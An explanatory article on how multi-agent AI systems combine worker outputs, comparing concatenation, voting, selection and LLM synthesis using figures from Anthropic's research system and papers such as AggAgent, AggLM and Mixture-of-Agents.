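# Combining the results of several AI worker agents: concatenation, LLM synthesis and structured aggregation

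## How work is divided among agents and why the results must be combined

A multi-agent AI system has several language models work separately on one task, then combines their outputs into one result. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies use multi-agent systems for web research, programming, customer service and mathematics. How a system combines the outputs determines what the user reads, and this step can introduce errors even when every model did its part well.

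An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. For example, it might request a web search, receive the results and request another search, continuing until it has something to return. A *worker agent* does one part of a larger task and returns a result. The *orchestrator* is the agent or ordinary program that divides the task, starts the workers and receives their results. The *aggregator* combines those results. It can be a program, a language model or both, and is often part of the orchestrator. Anthropic calls the orchestrator a "lead agent" and a worker a "subagent", and the programmer Simon Willison describes a sub-agent as a separate agent "with a fresh token context that solves a single problem".

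A token is the unit in which models read and write text, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. Providers charge by the token, so token counts also measure cost. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. The instructions, the user's question, each search result and the model's own earlier text all count toward this limit. Answers can get worse as the window fills.

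Dividing work among agents can keep irrelevant material out of the orchestrator's context. *Building multi-agent systems* (Anthropic, January 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that looks up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The lookup adds more than 2,000 tokens of order history to the agent's context, nearly all of it irrelevant to the fault. A separate worker can read that history in its own context window and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter, such as the order's status and date. The orchestrator then doesn't have whatever the worker left out. These token counts are illustrative figures from a code sketch, not measurements. Anthropic gives two other reasons for dividing work: independent parts can run in parallel, and an agent with twenty or more tools often struggles to pick the right one.

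### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how a commercial product, Claude's Research feature, does this. The feature answers open-ended questions by searching the web and a user's own files.

When a question arrives, the lead agent makes a plan and saves it outside its context window, because the system cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost. It then starts several subagents, typically three to five at once, and gives each an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and a boundary for its task. Each subagent searches on its own, evaluates the results, adjusts its next query and returns condensed findings. The lead agent reads the findings and either starts more subagents or writes the report. Finally, a separate CitationAgent goes through the report and the documents and identifies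 where citations belong.

The lead agent's instructions to the subagents mattered a good deal. In early versions, it gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", and one subagent explored the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Some early runs started 50 subagents for a simple query. Anthropic responded by adding rules to the prompt: one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a direct comparison, and more than ten for complex research.

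Two features of this design affect how far a reader can trust the final report. First, the lead agent writes from condensed findings, so a qualification that a subagent dropped is unlikely to reappear. Second, a separate pass adds citations after the report is written. Anthropic says this pass is meant to attribute every claim properly, but a passage found afterwards can show only that a source fits a sentence, not that the sentence came from that source. To avoid repeated retelling of code, reports and data visualisations, Anthropic recommended that subagents save them to files and pass the lead agent a short reference.

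### What division gains and what it costs

Anthropic's best-known figure for the system comes from an internal evaluation of mid-2025 models. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4, with subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One test question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found the answers by splitting the list among subagents, while the single agent searched one item after another and failed.

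Anthropic published the percentage without the scores behind it, and the comparison does not separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of using more tokens. By Anthropic's count, a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many, nearly 4 times the single agent's total. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens. This may be the best argument for workers, because a single agent whose context window is full has few good ways to use more tokens. The argument has since weakened because models now compact their older context and can work for longer.

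In January 2026 Anthropic reported that multi-agent systems generally use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. The extra tokens go to duplicating context across agents, sending messages between them, and summarizing for each handoff. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

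Using more tokens doesn't necessarily cost more, since workers can run on cheaper models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, from July 2026, Anthropic measured a Claude Fable 5 orchestrator with Claude Sonnet 5 workers at 96% of Fable 5's BrowseComp performance for 46% of the cost. The 2025 figure came from a different test, so the two do not form a trend. This setup saves money with a small loss in performance, whereas the selling point in 2025 was a better answer.

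By October 2026 Anthropic was advising many customers to recombine work they had divided among agents. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) reported that in several company deployments, a single agent that loads instructions and tools only when needed frequently beat a team of subagents on quality, and often on cost and speed. One customer measured roughly double the speed, according to *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* by the German technology writer Patrick Cornelißen (2026). Cornelißen pointed out that Anthropic named none of these customers and was promoting its own migration tools, but he also noted that Vals AI, a company that tests models, had found barely better results from agent teams at much higher cost. After one company merged its support agents, however, the main agent answered a question about a delivery date itself instead of checking with the shipping specialist.

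Anthropic kept three exceptions: when a single agent's performance measurably drops as its context fills, when parallel tasks benefit from fresh context windows, and when an agent picks the wrong tools or has conflicting instructions. Its own research system still uses subagents. So work is still divided when there is a lot to read and the parts are fairly independent, which is also when the aggregator has the most material to compress.

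### Same question or different parts

Workers' tasks can be related in two ways, and each calls for a different kind of combining. If several workers answer the same question, their outputs are alternatives. The aggregator can use *voting*, which takes the answer most workers gave, or *selection*, which keeps one worker's whole output and discards the others.

*Shattering the Illusion* (Cognizant, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that completed a task of more than a million steps without an error. Several agents attempt each step, and the system accepts the first action that leads every other by *k* votes. Suppose the attempts are independent, each is right with probability 0.9, and all wrong attempts choose the same action. With *k* = 3, the right action wins with probability 0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.1³), or about 0.9986, so the error rate falls from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 730. Voting would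 help far less if the agents shared a blind spot, because their errors would not be independent.

Voting and selection don't work when workers cover different parts of a question. If ten subagents each list the board members of a different company, there are no competing answers to vote on, and selecting one list would discard nine tenths of the answer. The aggregator has to fit the parts together, which is harder, especially when there is no way to check that they fit.

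In mathematics, a program can check the agents' results. *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), on the technology site ixbt.com, reports that Anthropic had a lead agent and 999 helpers reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They wrote it in Lean, a language whose checker verifies proofs mechanically, and a result counted only after the checker accepted it. Helpers could add finished pieces to a shared version of the project without anyone rewriting them.

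In software, compilers and tests reject many bad combinations, but merging can still become the slow part. An earlier agent swarm at Cursor, a maker of programming tools, had an integrator agent to resolve conflicts between workers' code. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, the integrator created more bottlenecks than it removed.

*Multi-agent coordination patterns* (Anthropic, 2026) warns that critical details are often lost when findings pass through an orchestrator several times. If the findings are prose, there is no compiler to catch the omission, and nothing in the finished text shows that details are missing.

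### An invented example

In this invented example, a doctor asks a multi-agent system how often patients on a drug suffer serious bleeding and what dose suits a patient with weak kidneys. The orchestrator starts three workers. Worker A reads a clinical trial, worker B reads a registry (a database of patients in ordinary care), and worker C reads the drug's official label.

| Worker | Source | Finding |
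| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Clinical trial | 12 of 400 treated patients had major bleeding (3.0%) |
| B | Patient registry | 48 of 1,200 patients had major bleeding (4.0%); the registry defines it more broadly than the trial |
| C | Drug label | Halve the dose when kidney filtration is below 30 millilitres per minute; no data below 15 |

A and B answer the same question, while C covers a different part, so this case needs both kinds of combining. Voting cannot settle the bleeding rate because the two answers have one vote each, and both may be correct for what they counted. C's finding is also easy to misapply. The dosing rule for filtration rates below 30 seems to cover a patient with a rate of 12, but the label has no data for such a patient.

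Describing exactly what an aggregator keeps or loses requires three more terms. A *claim* is one statement that can be true or false by itself, such as "12 of the 400 treated patients in the trial had major bleeding". "The rate was higher" is not a claim because it doesn't specify which rate or what it is being compared with.

A text *entails* a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is. Worker A's finding entails that 3.0% of the treated trial patients had major bleeding. It does not entail that the drug caused those 12 cases, since some people bleed without the drug and A reported no comparison group. Entailment is different from truth. If the trial miscounted, the 3.0% is wrong even though A's finding entails it, and the drug may well have caused all 12 cases even though A's finding does not entail that.

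*Provenance* is the record of where a claim came from and how it was processed. For the 3.0%, it would include the passage in the trial report, the worker that read it, and the division of 12 by 400. A doctor could use that record to find the passage and check what counted as major bleeding in the trial, which the percentage alone doesn't show.

There are three main ways to turn the three findings into one result:

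- *Concatenation* joins the workers' outputs unchanged, with or without labels. The doctor would receive A's, B's and C's findings one after another and would have to work out for herself why the two bleeding rates differ.
- *LLM synthesis* has a language model (LLM is short for large language model) read the workers' outputs and write one new text. The doctor would get a single readable answer, but its sentences are new, and some may be unsupported additions, claims that the workers' findings do not entail even when taken together.
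- *Structured aggregation* has the workers return records with fixed fields and merges these by stated rules. Each bleeding rate would arrive as a claim record, with its definition of bleeding and its source attached, so that a program could notice the mismatch before it put the two numbers side by side.

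## Concatenation: passing the workers' outputs on unchanged

In concatenation, an ordinary program waits for the workers to finish, puts their outputs in some order and joins them into one text. No language model rewrites anything, so the step takes almost no time and costs almost nothing.

The simplest form of concatenation puts one output straight after another, which can make clear sentences ambiguous. If worker A's output ends with a trial's bleeding rate and worker B's begins "The study defined major bleeding broadly", a reader may think "the study" is that trial. To prevent this, the program can write the worker's name and subtask above each output, copying both from the orchestrator's task list without interpreting the findings. Workers can also save their outputs to files, as Anthropic recommends for code and reports, so that the program joins only the file references. The combined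 text is then very short, but readers have to open each file to see the output.

A person can read the joined text as the final result. More often, the program pastes it into another model's prompt, and that model writes the answer the user sees. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows*, write the model's input as

x = u ∘ z₁ ∘ z₂ ∘ … ∘ zₘ

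where *u* is the instruction, *z*ⱼ is the output of worker *j*, *m* is the number of workers and ∘ means "followed by". Everything the workers returned is in *x*. The answer is a new text, though, so it can leave things out or add them.

### What joining guarantees

Concatenation keeps every claim the workers wrote and adds none. If the outputs are labeled by worker, a reader can trace a mistake to the worker that made it.

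This guarantee covers only the combining step. If worker A misread the trial or dropped a caveat, concatenation can't correct the error. It also leaves in contradictions and duplicates. Duplicates can mislead because two workers that read the same registry will both report its bleeding rate, and a reader may take this for independent confirmation.

With labels, the doctor in the drug example would receive this:

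> Bleeding rate, clinical trial (worker A): 12 of 400 treated patients had major bleeding (3.0%).
>
> Bleeding rate, patient registry (worker B): 48 of 1,200 patients had major bleeding (4.0%). The registry defines major bleeding more broadly than the trial.
>
> Dose with weak kidneys, drug label (worker C): The label recommends halving the dose when kidney filtration is below 30 millilitres per minute. It has no data for filtration below 15.

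The concatenated output includes all the caveats, but the doctor has to apply them. She might add the counts and get 60 of 1,600, or 3.75%, which mixes two definitions of bleeding. To compare the rates properly, she would need both definitions and perhaps a recount of the registry's cases under the trial's definition. She also has to check her patient's filtration rate against both of the label's limits.

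A less obvious gap is that no worker reported how often patients with weak kidneys bleed, which is probably what she most wants to know. Each worker did its own part, and concatenation has no step that compares the parts with the original question.

### What happens to the workers' errors

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of multi-agent system. In an announcement of the same title, Kim and Liu (2026) reported 180 configurations, where a configuration is one model in one kind of system on one benchmark. The current version of the paper has 260, across six benchmarks that include financial analysis, web browsing and programming.

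In the study's "independent" system, three agents work without communicating, and the aggregator concatenates their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In the "centralized" system, an orchestrator directs three agents over up to five rounds and checks their work before combining it. In the study's best-known result, the independent system amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and the centralized system by a factor of 4.4.

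The paper's amplification factor of 17.2 is a "trace-level" estimate, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. Kim and Liu explain amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, which makes it sound as if concatenated answers were wrong 17 times as often as a single agent's. The single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, so no system could fail even twice as often. The paper puts the ratio of actual failure rates at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The third column below gives that ratio, computed from the average success rates.

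| System | Tasks solved | Failures relative to a single agent | Trace-level factor | Turns per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent, outputs concatenated | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 27.7 |

Even if failures were rare, 17.2 would be too high for a ratio of failure rates. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a limit for agents that work on separate subtasks and make errors independently with equal probability. If any surviving error spoils the result, the combined result of *n* agents fails at most *n* times as often as one agent does, so the limit for three agents is 3.

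The independent system still scored almost ten percentage points lower than a single agent. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of concatenation, because the centralized system's orchestrator divided and redirected the work as well as combining the outputs, and that system took more than twice as many turns as the independent one. A direct test would give the same worker outputs to both aggregators.

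The type of task also made a large difference. On financial analysis, where agents can examine revenue, costs and the market separately, independent agents had a success rate 57% higher than a single agent's. On planning tasks in Minecraft, where each step depends on earlier ones, their success rate was 70% lower. Concatenation seems to work when the workers' outputs need little integration.

The types of error are better evidence about concatenation itself. Kim and colleagues measured logical contradictions at 16.8% in the independent system and 9.1% in the centralized one, and failures to account for something already established at 24.1% and 8.3%. Both figures for the independent system fall within the range for single agents, as one would expect if concatenation neither causes nor repairs these errors.

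These results come mostly from 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In web browsing tests with newer models, the independent system did 22% worse than a single agent when both used GPT-5.2, but 11% better when both used Gemini 3.0 Pro.

### How the length grows

If each of *m* workers returns *z* tokens under a label of *l* tokens, the joined text has *m*(*z* + *l*) tokens, so doubling the number of workers doubles the length. The table leaves out the labels and uses illustrative sizes: 50 tokens for a file reference, 1,000 for a condensed finding and 50,000 for a worker's full log, including its searches and the pages it read.

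| Workers | File references | Condensed findings | Full logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 150 | 3,000 | 150,000 |
| 10 | 500 | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 50,000 | 2,500,000 |

Ten condensed findings total roughly 7,500 words and take about half an hour to read. Fifty would take two and a half hours. The work of checking for contradictions grows faster than the reading time, because any two findings might conflict. Three workers' findings make 3 pairs to compare, ten make 45 and fifty make 1,225. A person can probably use three workers' joined findings as a final answer, but is unlikely to compare fifty properly.

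The context window sets a hard limit on how much text a model can take in. The models tested in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) had windows of 256,000 to 1 million tokens. Ten full logs would overflow the smallest window, and fifty would overflow all of them. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, therefore have the aggregator search the logs with tools. Some software instead cuts off text near the limit, as the test framework of Kim and colleagues did with conversation history. If this happens to joined outputs, the final model does not receive everything the workers returned.

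Longer inputs may help a little when they contain evidence. Liu and colleagues tested this on 53 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions require web search and other tools. A model that read only the workers' final outputs answered 24 correctly. With the full logs it answered 26 correctly, but it took 3.5 seconds instead of 1.1 to start its answer. With every message the workers wrote but no tool results, it answered 22 correctly. The differences in score are small enough to be chance, so they give little reason to pass on the full logs.

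### How well models use long inputs

A model may use a text badly even when the text fits in its context window. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. At the longest length, models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were close to perfect at finding a fact stated in the input, but did much worse when they had to work out an answer from the whole input. In one task, the input described coins moving between piles, and the model had to give the final count in each pile without using code. On this and similar tasks, the leading models often did no better than simple baseline strategies.

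An aggregator needs to recall single details, such as the dosing rule in worker C's output, and to combine information from every report, to work out a total from fifty reports, for example. *LEAPS* did not test worker reports, but its results are a reason to be careful about assuming that a model that can retrieve any one finding can also combine them all.

As inputs grow, some models get worse gradually and others abruptly. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on inputs of up to 1 million tokens. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lost only 5 to 15 points between 128,000 tokens and 1 million. GLM-4.7 fell from 30.1 points to 7.0 when the input doubled from 128,000 tokens to 256,000. An aggregator that uses a model like GLM-4.7 could work for ten workers but fail for twenty.

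Longer inputs can also lead models to make things up. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Some of the questions were about things that weren't in the documents. Most models fabricated answers more often with the longer input. For GLM 4.5 Air, the rate rose from 3.4% to 12.4%.

Length isn't the only cause of poor performance. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic tasks at 128,000 tokens and made them harder. It tested models including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and performance fell sharply as the difficulty rose. Shortening the joined text may therefore not be enough if the workers' findings are hard to reconcile.

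### Whether position still matters

Concatenation puts one worker's output first, another's last and the rest in between. The 2023 paper *Lost in the Middle* found that models did best when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end of the input, and *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) describes several later attempts to explain this effect. The effect has become less consistent in newer models but hasn't disappeared.

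Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a maths problem either in the middle or at the end of a long text. When the surrounding text contained other problems with worked solutions, three of the four newest models did about equally well in both positions, even at 64,000 tokens. The fourth, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 32 percentage points lower with the problem in the middle. When the surrounding problems were unanswered, all four models scored 16 to 56 points lower in the middle.

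These larger losses probably overstate the danger for an aggregator, whose question has a fixed place in the prompt. The researchers moved the question itself, and a model surrounded by unanswered questions may answer the wrong one. When they repeated the question at the end of an 8,000-token text, all nine models came back to within 4 points of their normal accuracy, so it seems sensible to put the instruction after the workers' outputs.

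*General Decision Models* (2026) varied the position of the evidence, which is closer to an aggregator's situation. It tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a restricted set of answers. All three were least accurate when the supporting sentence was near the middle of the text, and the texts were only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens long.

But picking out a single sentence is different from summarizing many contributions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B summarize 500 or 1,000 joined public comments, checked how well the summaries represented comments at each position, and found no consistent advantage for early or late ones. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) suggests another reason the effect may be small in practice, citing work on document search in which a favoured position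 helped misleading passages as much as useful ones.

The order of the outputs can still matter when workers differ in quality. In an example from *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026), a model combined answers from five workers of very different accuracy and did better when the most accurate workers came last than when they came first. It usually isn't known which workers are right, so an orchestrator can't choose the order this way. It could run the final model several times, shuffling the outputs each time, to check whether the answer changes. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) proposes this for its own system, which gives a judging model the candidate solutions in the same order on all three runs.

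### Parallel-Synthesis: joining internal states instead of text

When a model reads or writes a token, each of its layers computes numbers called keys and values, which the model uses to process later tokens. It stores them in a *KV cache* to avoid computing them again. With ordinary concatenation, the final model has to compute keys and values for all the workers' outputs, even though the workers already did so while writing them.

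Parallel-Synthesis, the method that Liu and colleagues published in June 2026, gives the final model the workers' caches instead of their text. The caches need adjustment because each worker wrote its output after a different context, while the final model normally reads one continuous text. The method first renumbers the token positions so that every output starts at the same point and no worker comes first or last, which the researchers think may reduce position bias. A small network then rescales and shifts the keys and values according to the length of each output and the number of workers. An adapter, a small set of additional weights, is trained to help the final model use several separate caches at once. This training raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 15.2% to 52.0%.

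The researchers tested Parallel-Synthesis with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on nine datasets. They used five workers for diagnosing database faults and three for everything else. Parallel-Synthesis matched or beat joined text on seven of the nine datasets. The biggest gain was on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, where accuracy rose from 23.3% to 46.7%, or from 7 to 14 of the 30 problems. The other gains were 3 percentage points or less.

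Joined text did better on a programming test (81.8% against 80.4%) and on GAIA (48 correct answers out of 165 against 44). Liu and colleagues suggest that text may represent search results and code more clearly. The differences are small, but research workers return search results, so a deep research system, whose agents search the web and write a long report with citations, may benefit less than a system for solving maths problems.

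The speed gain was more consistent. The final model produced its first token 2.5 to 11 times sooner than with joined text, though this figure doesn't include the time to generate the rest of the answer.

Parallel-Synthesis requires all the agents to run the same underlying model, so it would not work with a large lead model and smaller, cheaper workers. Developers also need access to the caches, which commercial model services generally don't provide. A person can't read a cache, so a developer who wants to check the answer later would also need to save the text that the workers write before their caches are passed on.

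## LLM synthesis: writing one new answer from several

Unlike concatenation, LLM synthesis can remove repetition, compare findings and answer the question directly. It can also drop or change what the workers found, and the user normally sees only the new text.

### How one round of synthesis works

A program first builds a prompt from the user's question, the workers' outputs and an instruction. *The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) includes a short prompt for mathematics. It contains the problem, the attempted solutions and a warning that any, all or none of them may be correct. The model must then correct mistakes, fill gaps, combine useful ideas and write a complete solution.

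Lee and colleagues used a more detailed prompt for long research reports. It requires the model to include every important point that any worker covered, using the best treatment of each. If workers contradict each other, the model has to decide which position is more defensible and commit to it. It may cite only web addresses from the workers' search results. The report has to read as one piece and must not mention agents, candidates or aggregation.

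A reader of such a report can follow its citations but can't tell how many workers there were, whether they agreed, or which one found a particular fact.

In the drug example, a good synthesis might look like this:

> Major bleeding affected 3.0% of treated patients in a clinical trial and 4.0% of patients in a registry. The registry defines major bleeding more broadly, so the two rates are not directly comparable. The label recommends halving the dose when kidney filtration is below 30 millilitres per minute, but has no data for filtration below 15.

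The doctor now gets the warning about the definitions right after the two rates. But the patient counts are gone, so she can't see that the trial's 3.0% is based on only 12 cases.

One round of synthesis costs much less than the workers' searching. In Lee and colleagues' tests with eight workers, it added 3.7% to the cost.

### Voting and selection as alternatives

If all the workers answered the same question, voting or selection can replace synthesis. A program that counts votes can also weight each one by the worker's stated confidence. When Lee and colleagues tested GLM-4.7-Flash on BrowseComp, plain voting was correct on 32.7% of the questions and weighted voting on 50.7%, probably because many wrong answers were low-confidence guesses.

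Voting works only when answers are short enough to match. Two workers almost never write the same report, and lists often differ by an item or two, so Lee and colleagues could use voting on only three of their six benchmarks.

Selection works for outputs of any length, but it needs a way to score them. The program might keep the answer with the highest stated confidence, or the one whose worker made the fewest tool calls. It can also use a reward model, a model trained to score answers, or a panel of language models that compares the outputs in pairs. Selection depends heavily on the scoring method. On Lee and colleagues' two benchmarks with long answers, the workers' confidence had almost no correlation with quality.

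Voting and selection return something that a worker wrote, so they can't introduce a claim that no worker made. They also can't repair an answer. If every worker made a different mistake, they can only return a wrong answer, while synthesis could in principle combine the workers' correct steps.

### Training a model to synthesize

Zhao and colleagues tested whether training makes a model better at writing one answer from several. They started with Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, and about 40,000 maths problems with known answers. For each problem, the small model wrote 128 solutions, which the researchers divided into 16 groups of eight. The model being trained as the aggregator read one group at a time and wrote its own solution. It received a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise, and the training made rewarded responses more likely. They called the trained model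 AggLM.

AggLM's accuracy depended on the mix of training examples. In many groups the most common answer was already correct, so a model could earn the reward by following the majority. Zhao and colleagues kept all the hard groups, in which the most common answer was wrong, and added half as many easy ones. With this mixture, AggLM scored 70.7% on AIME 2024. Training on hard groups alone gave 64.2%, barely above the untrained model's 63.6%, and including every easy group gave 66.2%.

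The table gives the percentage of problems solved from eight solutions by Qwen3-1.7B. HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One worker | 50.9 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| Selection by a reward model | 59.4 | 40.3 | 28.1 | 22.5 |
| Majority vote | 67.9 | 45.9 | 29.0 | 26.7 |
| Synthesis without training | 63.6 | 44.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
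| Synthesis by AggLM | 70.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.1 |
| At least one of the eight correct | 76.5 | 61.4 | 36.7 | 44.3 |

Without training, synthesis was about as good as voting. It did worse on both editions of AIME and slightly better on both editions of HMMT. Since counting votes takes almost no compute, prompting a small model to synthesize short maths answers seems hardly worthwhile. AggLM beat voting by 3 to 5 points on every test. Its advantage was largest when the workers' answers were scattered, which is when a correct answer is most likely to be in the minority.

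AggLM also beat voting when it combined solutions from a stronger model, Qwen3-8B. It solved 53.0% of the HMMT 2024 problems, compared with 44.6% for voting, but led by only one percentage point on AIME 2025.

This kind of training needs problems with known answers, which open research questions don't have. The reward also depends only on the final answer, so the training does not penalize an invented step in the explanation if the answer is right.

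### Letting the aggregator search the workers' logs

*AggAgent* (Lee et al., April 2026) searches the workers' logs, so it can check their final outputs against the evidence, which a model that reads only those outputs can't do.

The aggregator starts with the question and a few statistics about each log, such as its length and the tools the worker used. It then retrieves the workers' final answers and looks for disagreements. To check a claim, it searches a log for keywords and reads up to five consecutive steps around a match. When it has checked enough, it submits a new answer. It is instructed to trust what a worker's tools returned over what the worker concluded from it, and to judge an answer by how much evidence supports it rather than how many workers gave it.

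In the drug example, such an aggregator could open worker B's log and read how the registry defines major bleeding. A one-round aggregator has only B's remark that the definition is broader.

Lee and colleagues tested AggAgent on six benchmarks with three open models. Eight workers answered each question independently, and the same model served as both worker and aggregator. The table averages their published scores for two groups of tasks. The short-answer tasks are two versions of BrowseComp and a set of expert-level academic questions. The long-answer tasks are difficult medical questions and open-ended research questions, where a judging model scored each answer against a list of criteria.

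| Model and task | One worker | Majority vote | Selection by confidence | One-round synthesis | AggAgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, short | 33.8 | 39.5 | 50.3 | 52.3 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, short | 46.1 | 52.6 | 62.1 | 61.9 | 63.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, short | 53.4 | 61.0 | 68.2 | 67.2 | 69.6 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, long | 23.1 | – | 23.8 | 26.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, long | 26.7 | – | 27.7 | 34.2 | 38.7 |
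| MiniMax-M2.5, long | 24.8 | – | 23.9 | 32.9 | 34.9 |

For short answers, picking the most confident worker's answer was about as good as one-round synthesis. For long answers, that method was hardly better than using one worker, while one-round synthesis scored 3 to 8 points higher than one worker, and AggAgent scored 10 to 14 points higher.

Part of that difference comes from scoring answers by confidence, which was a poor guide to the quality of long answers. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison in which AggAgent inspected the logs as usual but had to return one worker's answer unchanged. This version was competitive on some search tasks but did much worse on long research tasks. They attribute this to short answers tending to be clearly right or wrong, while the good parts of long answers are spread across several workers' answers.

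The scoring may also favour synthesis. A report that collects points from eight workers will probably meet more of the listed criteria than any one worker's report. If the synthesis adds a claim that no worker made, its score drops only if a criterion penalizes that claim.

AggAgent added 5.7% to the workers' cost. Having a model summarize each log before the synthesis added 41% and did worse than one-round synthesis on the long-answer tasks. Giving the aggregator log excerpts from a single search scored lower than AggAgent. With GLM-4.7-Flash, the best version of that method averaged 44.5 over all six benchmarks, compared with AggAgent's 47.9. The aggregator seems to do better when it can follow up on a disagreement.

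When AggAgent was wrong even though at least one MiniMax-M2.5 worker was right, it had usually found the relevant evidence but misinterpreted or ignored it. Lee and colleagues found this in 68% and 58% of such cases in the two benchmarks that had the most of them. AggAgent failed to find the evidence in only about 11%.

They also describe AggAgent building a correct answer from logs that all ended in wrong ones, which neither voting nor selection can do. This seems to be rare. When MiniMax-M2.5 combined the work of GLM-4.7-Flash agents, AggAgent answered 72.7% of 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly. At least one worker was right on 72.0%, which is one question fewer.

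### Layered synthesis and the dispute over mixed teams

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to repeat the synthesis by arranging several different models in layers. The models in the first layer answer the question separately. Each model in the next layer reads all of those answers and writes its own, and this continues to the last layer.

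The amount of reading grows quickly with the number of models per layer. If a layer has three models and each writes a 1,000-token answer, the next layer's three models read a total of 9,000 tokens of earlier answers. With six models per layer, the total is 36,000.

Mixture-of-Agents, using only open models, scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to general instructions. GPT-4 Omni, then a leading commercial model, scored 57.5%. Those models are long out of date, and the comparison was between a team of models and a single call to one model, so it doesn't show whether the gain came from mixing different models or from generating and revising more answers.

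*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) questioned the value of mixing different models and proposed Self-MoA, which combines several answers from the same model. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026) report in *When Agents Disagree* that Self-MoA consistently outperformed teams of different models.

Mixing in weaker models lowers the average quality of the answers that the aggregator reads, but it also makes them more varied, which raises the chance that one of them is excellent. Maryanskyy and colleagues pointed out that both earlier studies combined answers by synthesis, so neither could show whether another method would make better use of a mixed team.

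### The selection bottleneck

Maryanskyy and colleagues proposed that variety helps only if the aggregator can recognize the best answer, and they called this limit the *selection bottleneck*. They describe the expected quality of the result, *Q*, with a simple formula:

Q = s·O + (1 − s)·M

*M* is the average quality of the team's answers, which is also the expected quality of one picked at random. *O* is the expected quality of the best answer in each set. *s* measures how well the aggregator selects. It is 0 for choosing at random and 1 for always picking the best answer.

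Let *μ* be the expected quality of the best single model working alone. The mixed team does better when *Q* is greater than *μ*. Setting the two equal and solving for *s* gives the threshold *s*\*:

s\* = (μ − M) / (O − M)

Suppose the team's answers have an average quality of *M* = 0.50, the best answer in each set averages *O* = 0.80, and the best model alone averages *μ* = 0.62. Then *s*\* = 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.40. An aggregator with *s* = 0.7 would get 0.71 from the team, which beats the single model. With *s* = 0.2 it would get only 0.56, so it would be better to use the single model and save the cost of running the others.

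Maryanskyy and colleagues tested the idea by giving teams of three workers 42 tasks, including programming, fiction, ethics, mathematics and summarizing documents. Three language models then judged whether the team's result or a single answer from Claude Opus was better. A win rate of 0.5 means the team did as well as Opus alone.

| Workers | How the answers were combined | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
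| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges select one | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Workers vote for one | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Synthesis | 0.179 | 0.312 |
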